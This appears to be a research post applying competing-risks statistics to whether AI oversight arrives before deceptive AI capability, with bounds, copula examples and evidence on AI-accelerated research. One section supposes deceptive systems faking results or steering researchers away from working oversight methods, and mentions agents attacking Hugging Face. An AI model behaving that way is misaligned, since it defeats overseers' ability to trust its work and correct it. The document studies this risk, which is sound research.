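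The supplement also gives evidence against the strictest form of the assumption. If the model were exactly right, some pair of factors would reproduce the deaths almost perfectly. But in a version that started at age 40, the best pair for white men left a total probability of 0.037 unexplained, far more than the typical sampling error of about 0.0006 estimated by simulation. Errors in the ages recorded in the census and on death certificates may explain part of this. Another version, which started at 45 and allowed separate factors before and after age 60, left only 0.002 unexplained. It still showed progress against cancer for white men, but put the gain at 22% to 27% before age 60 and only 1% to 9% after, a difference that a single stretching factor cannot show.

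The benefit of progress against one risk can depend on progress against another. If cardiovascular disease had stayed as deadly as in 1970, progress against cancer would have raised a white man's chance of living past 75 by at most 2.2 percentage points. Given the actual progress against cardiovascular disease, it raised that chance by between 2.7 and 10.8 points. Similarly, an advance in oversight may change the outcome of few races while deceptive capability keeps arriving early, but many more once something slows deceptive capability down. Someone who judged oversight research only by the outcomes it had changed so far could badly underrate it.

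### What to ask of a reported range

Any range narrower than Peterson's depends on an assumption, so a reader should ask what the assumption is and whether any evidence could have shown it to be wrong. The answers below are for the 100 races with constant hazards.

| Assumption | Chance that oversight is due by the date | Could a record of first events refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% to 80% | There is nothing to refute |
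| ρ between 1/2 and 2 | 38% to 55% | No |
| Clayton copula, τ between −1/3 and 1/3 | 37% to 60% | No |
| Oversight alone has a constant hazard | 45% to 80% | Yes |
| Independence | 45% | No |

The "yes" for a constant hazard comes from a statistical test by Bedford and Meilijson, which can reject a proposed timeline for oversight even when we don't know how the two times depend on each other.

Known differences between races give analysts more chances to find an assumption wrong. If races vary in how much money goes to oversight research, each level of funding has its own Peterson range. Willems and colleagues assume a formula linking characteristics such as funding to the chance of arrival, and keep only the versions that fit inside every range. This can greatly narrow the range for the effect of funding, and if no version fits, a test can reject the formula. *Nonparametric regression with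 dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) likewise describes a restriction that analysts can test without knowing how the censoring works.

A narrower question can sometimes be answered with fewer assumptions. In *Identifiability of the sign of covariate effects*, Lo and Wilke ask only whether a characteristic makes an event come earlier or later. They leave both timelines unspecified but assume that the dependence between them is the same at every level of the characteristic. If the characteristic is funding, this assumption could fail because better-funded oversight programmes might rely more heavily on the same AI systems that might become deceptive.

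All of these tests need many races, but there will be only one for AI. A forecaster who reports a range of 38% to 55% for that race should therefore state the limits on ρ, here a half and two, and explain why they weren't set wider. Limits of a fifth and five, for example, would give 34% to 69%.

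## What do two separate timelines imply about which event comes first?

Peterson's bounds use a record of which event came first to limit the stand-alone timeline for each event. People who forecast AI usually start with separate timelines for oversight and deceptive capability, but have no information about how the two are related. Amodei's essay, for example, gave separate dates for reliable interpretability and a "country of geniuses". Unless one timeline is far ahead of the other, two such timelines are consistent with a wide range of probabilities for which event comes first.

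Medical researchers have the same problem with drug trials. Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so a trial shows how many people recover with and without it, but not whether the same people would recover either way. Suppose 70% recover with the drug and 50% without it. The bounds in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* put the share of patients who recover only because of the drug between 20% and 50%. Assuming independence would give 35%, but that assumption is almost always unrealistic, according to the article.

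### Deriving the bounds

Suppose that, in 100 equally likely worlds, oversight's latent time has passed by year 5 in 60 and deceptive capability's in 45. Even if all 45 are among the 60, oversight comes first in the other 15, so the order probability is at least 15%. The same calculation for any other date gives another minimum, and the forecaster can use the largest.

The same argument works for deceptive capability. If it is 20 percentage points more likely than oversight to have arrived by some date, the probability that it comes first is at least 20%, and the probability that oversight comes first is at most 80%.

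In symbols, let F_O(t) be the chance that oversight's latent time O is no later than t, and F_D(t) the same for deceptive capability's latent time D. Then

max over t of [F_O(t) − F_D(t)] ≤ P(O < D) ≤ 1 − max over t of [F_D(t) − F_O(t)].

Both differences are zero before either event can happen, so neither maximum is negative.

It is harder to prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without more information. Andrei Kolmogorov had asked the more general question of what we can conclude about the sum of two quantities if we know their separate distributions. A race is a special case, because oversight wins when the sum of O and −D is below zero. Makarov (1981), in *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables*, found the exact bounds, and Ludger Rüschendorf found them independently in 1982. Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer (1987), in *Best-possible bounds for the distribution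 of a sum*, derived them again from a known inequality about copulas and proved that they are the best possible. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, closed a remaining gap in the proof. For any two timelines and either bound, some joint distribution comes as close to the bound as you like.

### Hazards of 0.2 and 0.3

If oversight and deceptive capability, each considered separately, have constant hazards of 0.2 and 0.3 a year, their average arrival times are 5 years and 3.3 years. If the times are also independent, oversight comes first with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%.

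If we don't assume the two arrival times are independent, the lower bound on the probability that oversight comes first is zero, because oversight is never more likely than deceptive capability to have arrived by a given date. The gap between the two arrival probabilities at time t is exp(−0.2t) − exp(−0.3t), which is largest at t = 10 ln 1.5, or about 4.05 years. By then deceptive capability has arrived with probability 70.4% and oversight with probability 55.6%. There is therefore at least a 14.8% chance that deceptive capability has arrived and oversight has not, so the probability that oversight comes first is at most about 85%.

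The two timelines therefore allow any order probability from 0% to 85%. These are some of the ways to fill in the missing information:

| How the two times go together | Chance that oversight comes first |
|---|---|
| Oversight always takes 1.5 times as long | 0% |
| Gumbel–Hougaard copula with τ = 1/2 | 31% |
| Independent | 40% |
| The earlier one event is, the later the other | 43% |
| The pattern most favourable to oversight | 85% |

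The first row describes a world in which one uncertain factor, such as the overall pace of AI research, lengthens or shortens both times together. If deceptive capability has a constant hazard of 0.3 and oversight always takes 1.5 times as long, then oversight has a constant hazard of 0.2, as the forecaster believes, but it always arrives after deceptive capability.

The last row is stranger because oversight usually arrives first, even though deceptive capability is more likely to have arrived by any given date. Frank and colleagues give a method for constructing such extreme cases, which is easy to adapt to a race. The 15% of worlds in which oversight is slowest get the earliest 15% of the dates for deceptive capability. The remaining dates are paired in order, earliest with earliest. In the first group, deceptive capability arrives within about six months and oversight takes more than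 nine and a half years. In all the other worlds, oversight arrives slightly ahead. Deceptive capability has the earlier timeline overall because it arrives years before oversight in the first group and only slightly after it in the rest.

It is hard to think of a reason why AI would follow exactly this pattern, so a forecaster can reasonably give it little weight. But vague knowledge of how the two timelines depend on each other doesn't rule it out. Kendall's τ, the measure of concordance, is about one half in this pattern and one half in the second row, where oversight comes first in only 31% of races. So a forecaster could know both timelines and the strength of their association and still not know which event is more likely to come first.

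The same kind of argument limits how likely oversight is to win by at least a year. It compares the chance that deceptive capability has arrived by some date with the chance that oversight had arrived a year before that date. In this example, the limit is at most 73%. Zhang and Richardson point out that, in general, no single joint distribution reaches all such bounds at once. For example, the pattern that gives oversight 85% of the wins gives it a lead of a year or more in only 8% of worlds. In more than a quarter of its wins, the lead is under a month.

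### Identical timelines and ties

If a forecaster thinks both events will happen next year and considers every day equally likely for each, the two timelines are identical. By any given date, both events are equally likely to have happened, so the bounds on the probability that a particular one comes first are 0% and 100%.

The probability that oversight comes first can be close to 100% if deceptive capability arrives the day after oversight in every case but one. In that case, oversight arrives on 31 December and deceptive capability on 1 January of the same year. Oversight then comes first for 364 of its 365 possible dates. Pairing by the hour or the minute brings the probability even closer to 100%. But oversight can't come first every time, because its average date would then have to be earlier, and identical timelines have identical averages.

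Zhang and Richardson show exactly when a bound can't be reached like this. The upper bound on the probability that oversight comes first is unreachable only if deceptive capability's lead stays at its maximum over a stretch of time in which both events are still becoming more likely to have happened. With identical timelines, the lead is always zero, so the condition holds. With hazards of 0.2 and 0.3, the lead peaks at a single moment, so some joint distribution reaches the 85% bound exactly.

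If a tie counts as a win for oversight, the upper bound can always be reached. With identical timelines, the simplest way to reach it is for both events always to happen at the same moment. Oversight is then certain to win, even though it never arrives before deceptive capability.

Exact ties hardly matter if forecasters think in continuous time. But many forecasts are by calendar year, and then ties are common. Here is an invented pair:

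| | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Deceptive capability | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The chance that oversight arrives in an earlier year than deceptive capability is between 10% and 70%, rising to between 40% and 100% if arriving in the same year also counts. The 40% minimum holds because oversight has a 40% chance of arriving in 2028, the earliest year either can arrive.

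A widely used formula for these bounds can set the minimum too low. Williamson and Downs published this version, which applies to differences, in 1990, and Fan and Park (2010) used it in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* to study the effects of medical and social programmes. Zhang and Richardson found that it leaves out the chance that a quantity takes exactly the value in question. For the yearly forecasts above, it would put the chance that oversight is no later than deceptive capability at 10% or more, which is true but much weaker than the correct minimum of 40%. In Zhang and Richardson's own example, a treatment with three possible outcomes, it gives a minimum of 0% instead of 20%. Their correction leaves the upper bounds unchanged.

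### A speed-up that acts equally on both events

Much of the disagreement about AI timelines is about how fast research will go. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human research labour would probably make technology develop very rapidly. If so, both events could happen much sooner than today's pace suggests, but speeding both up equally would not change which comes first.

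To see why, measure progress in years of work at today's pace. In a given world, oversight needs O years of such work and deceptive capability needs D. Let s(u) be the factor by which research on both runs faster at time u. The work done by time t is then

A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ s(u) du.

Oversight arrives when A(t) reaches O, and deceptive capability arrives when A(t) reaches D. Since A(t) never decreases, it reaches the smaller of O and D first, so the speed-up does not change which event comes first.

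The proof also holds if the factor changes over time. Research could run at twice today's pace for a year, stop for six months and then run at fifty times today's pace. The factor could also differ from world to world, and the forecaster doesn't need to know it. These changes don't affect which event comes first in any given world, so they don't affect the order probability. The only exception is a permanent halt before the first event, in which case neither event happens.

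In *How useful is “Progress”?*, Christiano (2013) made a similar, informal argument that speeding up progress in general changes how soon people reach an outcome, but not which outcome they reach.

Doubling the pace of everything in the ten imaginary races would still leave oversight with six wins, but its average lead in those six would shrink from 16 months to eight. The average exposure period would also halve if deceptive systems didn't affect oversight research. The answers to questions with a deadline would change too. By the end of year 4, oversight has come first in four of the ten races at the original pace, but in all six of its wins at double the pace. A forecaster who hears that research is faster might be right to raise the chance that "oversight wins by 2030", but that news alone would be no reason to raise the chance that oversight ever wins.

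The proof depends on progress toward both events speeding up by the same factor at the same time. AI help with research may well speed up progress toward one event more than the other, which can change which event comes first.

### When one timeline is far enough ahead

Two timelines settle or nearly settle the order if, by some date, one event is very likely to have happened and the other is very unlikely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster's median is 4 years for oversight and 12 years for deceptive capability. The forecaster gives each event a 95% chance of happening within a factor of two of its median, which means 2 to 8 years for oversight and 6 to 24 for deceptive capability. If both timelines are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, then just before year 7 there is a 94% chance that oversight has arrived and a 6% chance that deceptive capability has. The difference is 88 points,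 so the probability that oversight comes first is at least 88%, regardless of how the two times depend on each other. If they are independent, it is 99%.

When both timelines are bell curves with equal spread, a formula from Frank and colleagues gives the guaranteed chance of winning the race as 2Φ(L/2σ) − 1, where L is the distance between the two medians, σ is the standard deviation of each curve, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a logarithmic scale, L is the logarithm of the ratio of the medians, which is ln 3 here. The guarantee depends only on the ratio of the lead to the spread. It is 68% when the medians are two standard deviations apart and 95% when they are four apart.

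Constant hazards are much less favourable because they spread the probability widely. Even an event with a long average wait could happen tomorrow, and an event with a short average wait could take decades.

| Oversight's hazard compared with deceptive capability's | Oversight's guaranteed chance of coming first | Its chance under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25% | 67% |
| 5 times | 53% | 83% |
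| 10 times | 70% | 91% |
| 50 times | 90% | 98% |

The upper bound is 100% in every row. Oversight is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of arriving first only if its average arrival time is about one-fiftieth of that of deceptive capability. Few people would claim such a large lead for either event.

These guarantees also depend on the forecaster's timelines being right. If each cumulative probability could be off by five percentage points, the guaranteed 88% in the earlier example would drop to 78%, since the errors in the two timelines could add up. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends Makarov's bounds to timelines that may be wrong. It measures the error by how far probability would have to be moved to turn the assumed distribution into the true one.

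### Uncertain dates with a settled order, and the reverse

Suppose the forecaster with medians of 4 and 12 years is also unsure about the overall pace of AI research, which could shorten or lengthen the time to both events by the same factor. The forecaster is again 95% confident that this factor is at most five in either direction, and this uncertainty is independent of the others. The 95% range for oversight then widens to between about eight months and 23 years, and the range for deceptive capability to between about two and 69 years.

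Someone who saw only these wide timelines could conclude only that oversight has at least a 46% chance of coming first. But the forecaster knows that the new doubt applies equally to both events, so they can still conclude that the chance is at least 88%. Publishing only the two timelines would leave out most of what the forecaster knows about the order. The forecaster would do better to also publish the probability that oversight comes first, or at least to explain which doubts apply to both events.

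Forecasters can also know both dates precisely and still not know the order. In the example where both events are certain to happen next year, the forecaster knows each date to within twelve months, which is far better than anyone can do for AI. But the probability that one event comes before the other could be almost anything. Narrowing both timelines to the same week wouldn't help if they remained identical. Evidence about the difference between the two times would help, such as whether the last obstacle to deceptive capability is one that oversight researchers must overcome first.

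## Why would the two arrival times depend on each other?

To forecast which event will come first, a forecaster needs a timeline for each and some knowledge of how the two arrival times are related. In AI, they could be related because alignment and capabilities research use the same resources, or because one event changes the work that leads to the other.

### Compute, money and AI researchers

Oversight research and general AI research both need computing power, money and skilled people, and both increasingly use AI systems as researchers. The supply of these resources is growing at a rate that is hard to predict. AI companies have more money for compute as their revenue grows, and Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised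 rate of 8 times so far in 2026.

A shared resource makes the two times dependent only if the forecaster is unsure about it. Suppose half of all possible worlds are rich in compute, with yearly hazards of 0.32 for oversight and 0.48 for deceptive capability, and half are poor, with hazards of 0.08 and 0.12. The times are independent within each kind of world, but a forecaster who doesn't know which kind is real should treat early deceptive capability as evidence of a rich world, and so expect oversight sooner too. At the start, oversight's hazard averages 0.2 across all worlds, but 0.27 across those where deceptive capability arrives almost at once, because four in five of those are rich.

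If the forecaster is instead unsure how companies will divide their resources, early arrival of one event makes early arrival of the other less likely. Suppose the hazards are 0.3 for oversight and 0.2 for deceptive capability in worlds where companies favour safety, and 0.1 and 0.4 where they don't. Oversight's hazard again averages 0.2 at the start, but only 0.17 where deceptive capability arrives almost at once. The ratio ρ, which Slud and Rubinstein used to compare lost races with open ones, therefore starts at about 1.4 in the first example and 0.8 in the second, though oversight comes first 40% of the time in both. A forecaster who knows only that both events depend on compute can't tell whether ρ should be above or below 1.

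### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

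The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

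Unreleased models make it harder to believe that the pace of progress hasn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that it hadn't, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's tests of public models show that the abilities AI research needs are improving fast but also becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

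Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a securities filing that Cotra quotes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

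OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more uneven results. The company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These figures don't measure how much agents speed up research. If agents did half of all research work instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before.

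Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That help could matter a great deal without pushing progress above its earlier trend, if progress was otherwise getting harder. The situation may also have changed in the few weeks between the report and the interview, or the difference may be that people speak more loosely in interviews than in safety reports.

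Indirect measures don't settle the disagreement. METR (2026) found in a May review that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people are bad at answering such questions. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, tried to infer the speed-up from how much code Anthropic's researchers write. If other work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of their time, faster coding can at most double their useful output of code. A larger rise in the total amount of code would suggest that the bottleneck isn't strict, or that much of the extra code has little value. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his modelling.

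Even well-informed people misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A forecaster should therefore be quite unsure about the future pace, and any uncertainty that affects both events makes their arrival times more dependent.

### Does oversight research speed up as much?

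If research on both events accelerates equally, their order stays the same, as the previous section showed, but an unequal speed-up could change it. Oversight wins six of the ten imaginary races. If deceptive capability instead arrives twice as fast and oversight research doesn't speed up, oversight wins none. If deceptive capability arrives only 1.4 times as fast, oversight wins two. Those factors are close to METR's two estimates for general capabilities, though nobody has shown that deceptive capability advances at the same rate as a general index.

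Oversight research probably has the best chance of keeping up on problems that can be scored, because an AI agent can try many methods, measure each one and keep whatever works. But success on these problems would be weaker evidence about failures that nobody can measure yet, and a good test of oversight would have to cover some of those failures.

Choosing what to work on is a different skill and harder to score. If a model and experts made the same choice in 60 of 100 pairs of safety research proposals, the margin of error on that 60% would be about ten points either way, so an evaluator could barely tell the model's choices from random guesses.

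The contrast between these two kinds of work fits an argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Some safety research is experimental, and people can check it much as they check other experiments. Other safety research is conceptual, such as working out whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations that nobody can safely test. Bad conceptual work is harder to spot, which makes it harder to train an AI to do such work well and to catch one that does it badly on purpose.

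But Carlsmith also argued that automating the experimental part would help with the rest, for example by producing better ways to tell whether an AI researcher is trustworthy. General AI research needs judgement too. METR's estimate mostly concerns well-specified tasks, so the less clearly specified parts of capabilities research may also be lagging. A company can also compensate for a smaller speed-up by giving safety research a larger share of its compute, if it accepts slower progress elsewhere.

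Another argument is that when models improve faster, safety researchers have fewer months to study each generation before the next one replaces it. AI help could make up for this by letting them do more in those months, except for work that can't be hurried. Suppose a quarter of the time in oversight research goes to such work, like watching deployed systems over long periods or getting people to agree on what counts as safe. If AI doubles the pace of the rest, oversight research as a whole goes only 1.6 times as fast. If AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the whole goes about 3.1 times as fast.

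If the arrival times are independent, with hazards of 0.2 for oversight and 0.3 for deceptive capability, oversight has a 40% chance of coming first before any speed-up. If deceptive capability gets the full speed-up, that chance falls to 35% with a twofold speed-up and 17% with a tenfold one. So even a small slow component in oversight work makes oversight much less likely to come first if AI research becomes very fast.

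Capabilities research has slow parts too, such as large training runs. If these also make up a quarter of the work, the effect cancels out. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so it's hard for outsiders to judge. I'm inclined to call this the weakest part of the public evidence, since nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much AI speeds up oversight research as a whole.

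### How the first event can change the second

The two arrival times can also depend on each other because people and AI systems react to events. Deceptive capability might cause an incident serious enough that companies put far more effort into oversight. There are mild precedents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and security, and that new safeguards were guiding the pace of development.

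It is much less clear that such reactions slow anything down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules around the time the company described how AI was speeding up its research. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) notes a similar contrast between Amodei's calls to slow down and the pace at Anthropic.

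Deceptive systems could also damage oversight research by faking results or quietly steering researchers away from methods that would work. Automating the research can help oversight keep up, but the more of it AI does, the more damage deception could do. If AI does half of the oversight work and that half becomes worthless, the hazard rate for oversight's arrival halves. If nobody notices the deception, there will be no incident to prompt a reaction.

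If oversight comes first, companies may feel safe enough to deploy stronger systems sooner, which would make deceptive capability arrive earlier. This is less worrying than the reverse, as long as the oversight still works on those stronger systems.

### Four states instead of two latent times

Latent times are an awkward way to describe reactions. If deceptive systems change the research from year 2 onwards in race 8 of the imaginary ten, oversight's latent time of year 10 is only the date it would have arrived without that change.

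Prentice, Kalbfleisch and colleagues (1978), in *The Analysis of Failure Times in the Presence of Competing Risks*, objected to latent times for this reason. They argued that such times have no clear physical meaning, rest on unwarranted assumptions and can't be identified from data. They preferred hazards that observers can estimate. They also argued that the question of how often one kind of failure would occur if another were removed is not well posed until someone specifies how the removal works.

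A multi-state model is one way to follow this advice. At any moment, the world is in one of four states: neither event has happened, only oversight has arrived, only deceptive capability has arrived, or both have. Every race starts in the first state, and each possible move to another state has its own hazard. The hazard of oversight can therefore change when deceptive capability arrives.

Suppose the hazards from the starting state are 0.2 for oversight and 0.3 for deceptive capability. The first event arrives after two years on average, and oversight again comes first 40% of the time. Nothing that happens after the first event can change that figure. But the hazard of oversight after deceptive capability has arrived determines how long the exposure period lasts:

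| Oversight's hazard after deceptive capability | Chance that oversight comes first | Mean exposure once deceptive capability has come first | Mean wait for oversight over all races | Chance of being exposed at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (half the research becomes worthless) | 40% | 10 years | 8 years | 27% |
| 0.2 (no reaction) | 40% | 5 years | 5 years | 13% |
| 0.4 (an incident doubles the effort) | 40% | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 3% |

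The mean exposure is one divided by the hazard. Deceptive capability arrives first in 60% of races, so the mean wait for oversight is the two years before the first event plus 60% of the mean exposure.

Forecasts of the wait for oversight often cause confusion because they can refer to two different dates. One forecaster might expect oversight to take eight years on average and another five, even if they agree about everything. The first is forecasting when oversight will actually arrive, taking into account the harm that deceptive systems do to the research. The second is forecasting when it would arrive if somebody held back deceptive capability without affecting the research. Anyone who publishes a timeline for oversight should say which date it forecasts. The bounds on order from the previous section work for either date, but only if the timelines for oversight and deceptive capability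 belong to the same joint forecast.

The multi-state model alone isn't enough to estimate how long oversight would take to arrive if deceptive capability were held back. The forecaster has to set the hazard of deceptive capability to zero and then decide what the hazard of oversight would be, which depends on how the capability is held back. Under a rule that keeps advanced models inside the laboratory, the hazard of oversight might stay at 0.2 per year, for an average wait of five years. A halt to training might lower it to 0.1, for an average wait of ten years.

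The probability that oversight comes first stays at 40% only because the reactions in the table begin after the first event. People can also react earlier, to warning signs. If an incident at the end of year 1 doubled the hazard of oversight in every race still open, oversight would come first in about 50% of all races. The attack on Hugging Face might be such a warning sign, but only if it has a lasting effect on how much oversight research gets done.

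Further moves are easy to add to the model. Oversight that was adequate for one generation of models might fail on the next, moving the world from "both" back to "deceptive capability only". If that happens at a rate of 0.1 a year and researchers restore adequate oversight at a rate of 0.2 a year, the world eventually spends a third of its time exposed, whichever event came first, so a policymaker would learn very little about the long run from a forecast of the order.

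### When observers can still see the second event

Ordinary competing-risks data stop at the first event. Fine, Jiang and Chappell (2001), in *On semi-competing risks data*, studied a setting where only one of the two events prevents the other. If a cancer patient relapses and later dies, doctors record both dates, but a patient who dies first can never relapse.

An AI race could have the same one-sided structure. If adequate oversight comes first, observers can keep watching for deceptive capability. If deceptive capability comes first and the systems permanently prevent adequate oversight, observers will never record an arrival date for oversight. In less extreme cases, oversight research continues and observers can eventually record both dates.

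Seeing the second event removes some of the uncertainty that Tsiatis's theorem describes. Across many races, observers could compare the hazard of oversight before and after deceptive capability arrives, but they couldn't tell from the dates alone why the hazard changed.

In the example of worlds that are rich or poor in compute, nobody reacts to anything, and the hazard of oversight in each world is constant. Yet observers who pooled the races would see the hazard rise from 0.2 at the start to 0.27 just after an early arrival of deceptive capability. They might think people had responded well to an incident, when the early arrival is only evidence that they are in a fast world. This mistake matters for policy because a government could end up relying on a response that won't happen.

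To separate the two explanations, observers would have to compare races with the same amount of compute. If differences in compute explained the apparent reaction, it would vanish in that comparison. There is only one real race, but observers could at least track how much money, compute and staff time go to oversight research, and check whether that amount grows faster after an incident than it did before.

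## Can many smaller races stand in for one that happens once?

Comparing races with equal compute requires many races, and so does almost everything else in competing-risks theory. Advanced AI has only one history, but that history contains smaller races. For example, a developer might worry that models will learn to cheat on coding tests, and try to have a working countermeasure before the models get good at it. Several companies run that race separately, it starts again with each generation of models, and there are races for other kinds of misbehaviour too. Software security has thousands of similar races between people who repair flaws and people who attack them.

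### Counting the smaller races

Five companies, eight kinds of misbehaviour and three generations of models would make 120 races. A forecaster would learn much less from them than from 120 independent races, because the companies read the same papers, hire from the same pool and buy the same chips. If the outcomes of any two races have a correlation of r, then n races show oversight's usual share of wins about as precisely as

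n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0.3, the 120 races are worth 3.3 independent races, and so are a million. If r is 0.05, they are worth about 17. Any figure for r in AI would be a guess.

It is also unclear how to combine the chances of winning the smaller races into a chance of winning the big one. Suppose oversight is adequate only if developers have a countermeasure in time for each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, and they have a 90% chance of winning each race. Their chance of winning all ten is 35% if the races are independent, and 90% if the races are always all won or all lost together. If we know nothing about how the outcomes are related, the chance could be anything from zero to 90%.

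Even a large number of independent races wouldn't reveal oversight's stand-alone timeline, by Tsiatis's theorem. For that, the races need some extra structure.

### Races that differ in known ways

Tsiatis's theorem treats all races alike. If races differ in ways that observers can record, such as how much compute a company has, those differences may reveal how the two times depend on each other. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, proved this for a broad class of models. In these models, the chance that oversight takes longer than s and deceptive capability takes longer than t is

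K(exp(−a(s)f), exp(−b(t)g)).

The factors f and g show how much a race's recorded characteristics speed up oversight and deceptive capability. The functions a and b give the pattern over time that all races share, and K describes the dependence. Observers don't need to know any of these in advance.

Heckman and Taber outline the proof in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*. At the very start, hidden differences have not yet affected which races are still undecided, so the early rates at which each event wins give f and g. Observers then fix one date and compare the share of undecided races across all combinations of f and g, which gives K. Finally, they look at races where g is close to zero. Deceptive capability almost never arrives in those races, so they can observe oversight's timeline directly.

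The earlier example of worlds rich or poor in compute shows how this helps. Oversight on its own has a 56% chance of arriving within five years, but an analyst who assumes independence would calculate 48% from the record. The same calculation gives 55% in races where some recorded characteristic cuts the hazard of deceptive capability to a tenth, and 56% where it cuts the hazard to a hundredth.

The comparison also shows the dependence. At year 5, oversight's hazard among open races is 0.09 in ordinary races and 0.13 in those where deceptive capability has a tenth of its usual hazard. The second figure is higher because fewer of the fast worlds have already dropped out, even though the characteristic has no effect on oversight itself.

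The proof requires f and g to take every combination of positive values. Heckman and Taber write that one characteristic can be enough, if it affects the two events differently and can take any value. This seems to be a mistake, because a single characteristic moves f and g together along one curve and misses every combination off that curve. The proof needs at least two characteristics.

In AI, the obvious candidates are a company's compute for general research and its spending on oversight, but they probably don't vary enough. The most informative races would combine full-strength oversight research with almost no chance of deceptive capability, but a company too small to build a dangerous model will often be too small to study one. Companies also choose how much to spend. If one spends more on oversight because its staff have seen worrying signs, high spending will be correlated with early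 deceptive capability for a reason that the forecasting model leaves out.

Abbring and Van den Berg, in *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model*, prove that weaker conditions are enough to identify the model if the dependence comes from unobserved factors that multiply the hazards. But even an identified model may be of little practical use. Heckman and Taber discuss one that is identified in the usual sense but nobody can estimate consistently, so the estimates need not approach the truth as the data grow.

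### Several races for each company

Observers could also learn about dependence by following the same company through several races. Suppose each company is either fast or slow, with the hazards of the rich and poor worlds respectively, and stays that way across model generations, but observers can't see which companies are fast. At the start of a race, deceptive capability has an average hazard of 0.3. Among companies where oversight won the previous race almost at once, the hazard is 0.41, because four in five of them are fast. Observers can measure both hazards and infer from the difference that early oversight tends to go with early deceptive capability.

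Abbring and Van den Berg extend their result to repeated races. *Nonparametric Identification in Nonseparable Duration Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Bonev, 2025) shows that repeated races can identify the timelines under looser assumptions about how recorded characteristics affect the hazards. The result also allows one race to influence the next. However, the hidden traits must affect at least two successive races in the same way. Bonev doesn't propose an estimation method.

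Successive generations of models at one company are the natural candidate for the smaller races, but the assumption that the company's hidden traits stay fixed looks weak. Companies reorganise, hire, and hand more of their research work over to AI, so one that was slow two generations ago may be fast now.

Repeated races can also mislead because popular models assume that the same hidden traits connect successive races and connect the two events within a race. Wilke (2020), in *A Nested Copula Duration Model for Competing Risks with Multiple Spells*, separates these two connections and finds that repeated races identify only the connection between races. For example, some kinds of misbehaviour may be both easy for models to learn and easy for developers to catch. This would connect the times of the two events within a race, but it would not connect that race to the same company's next one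 if the next one is about a different misbehaviour.

### Factors that affect only one event

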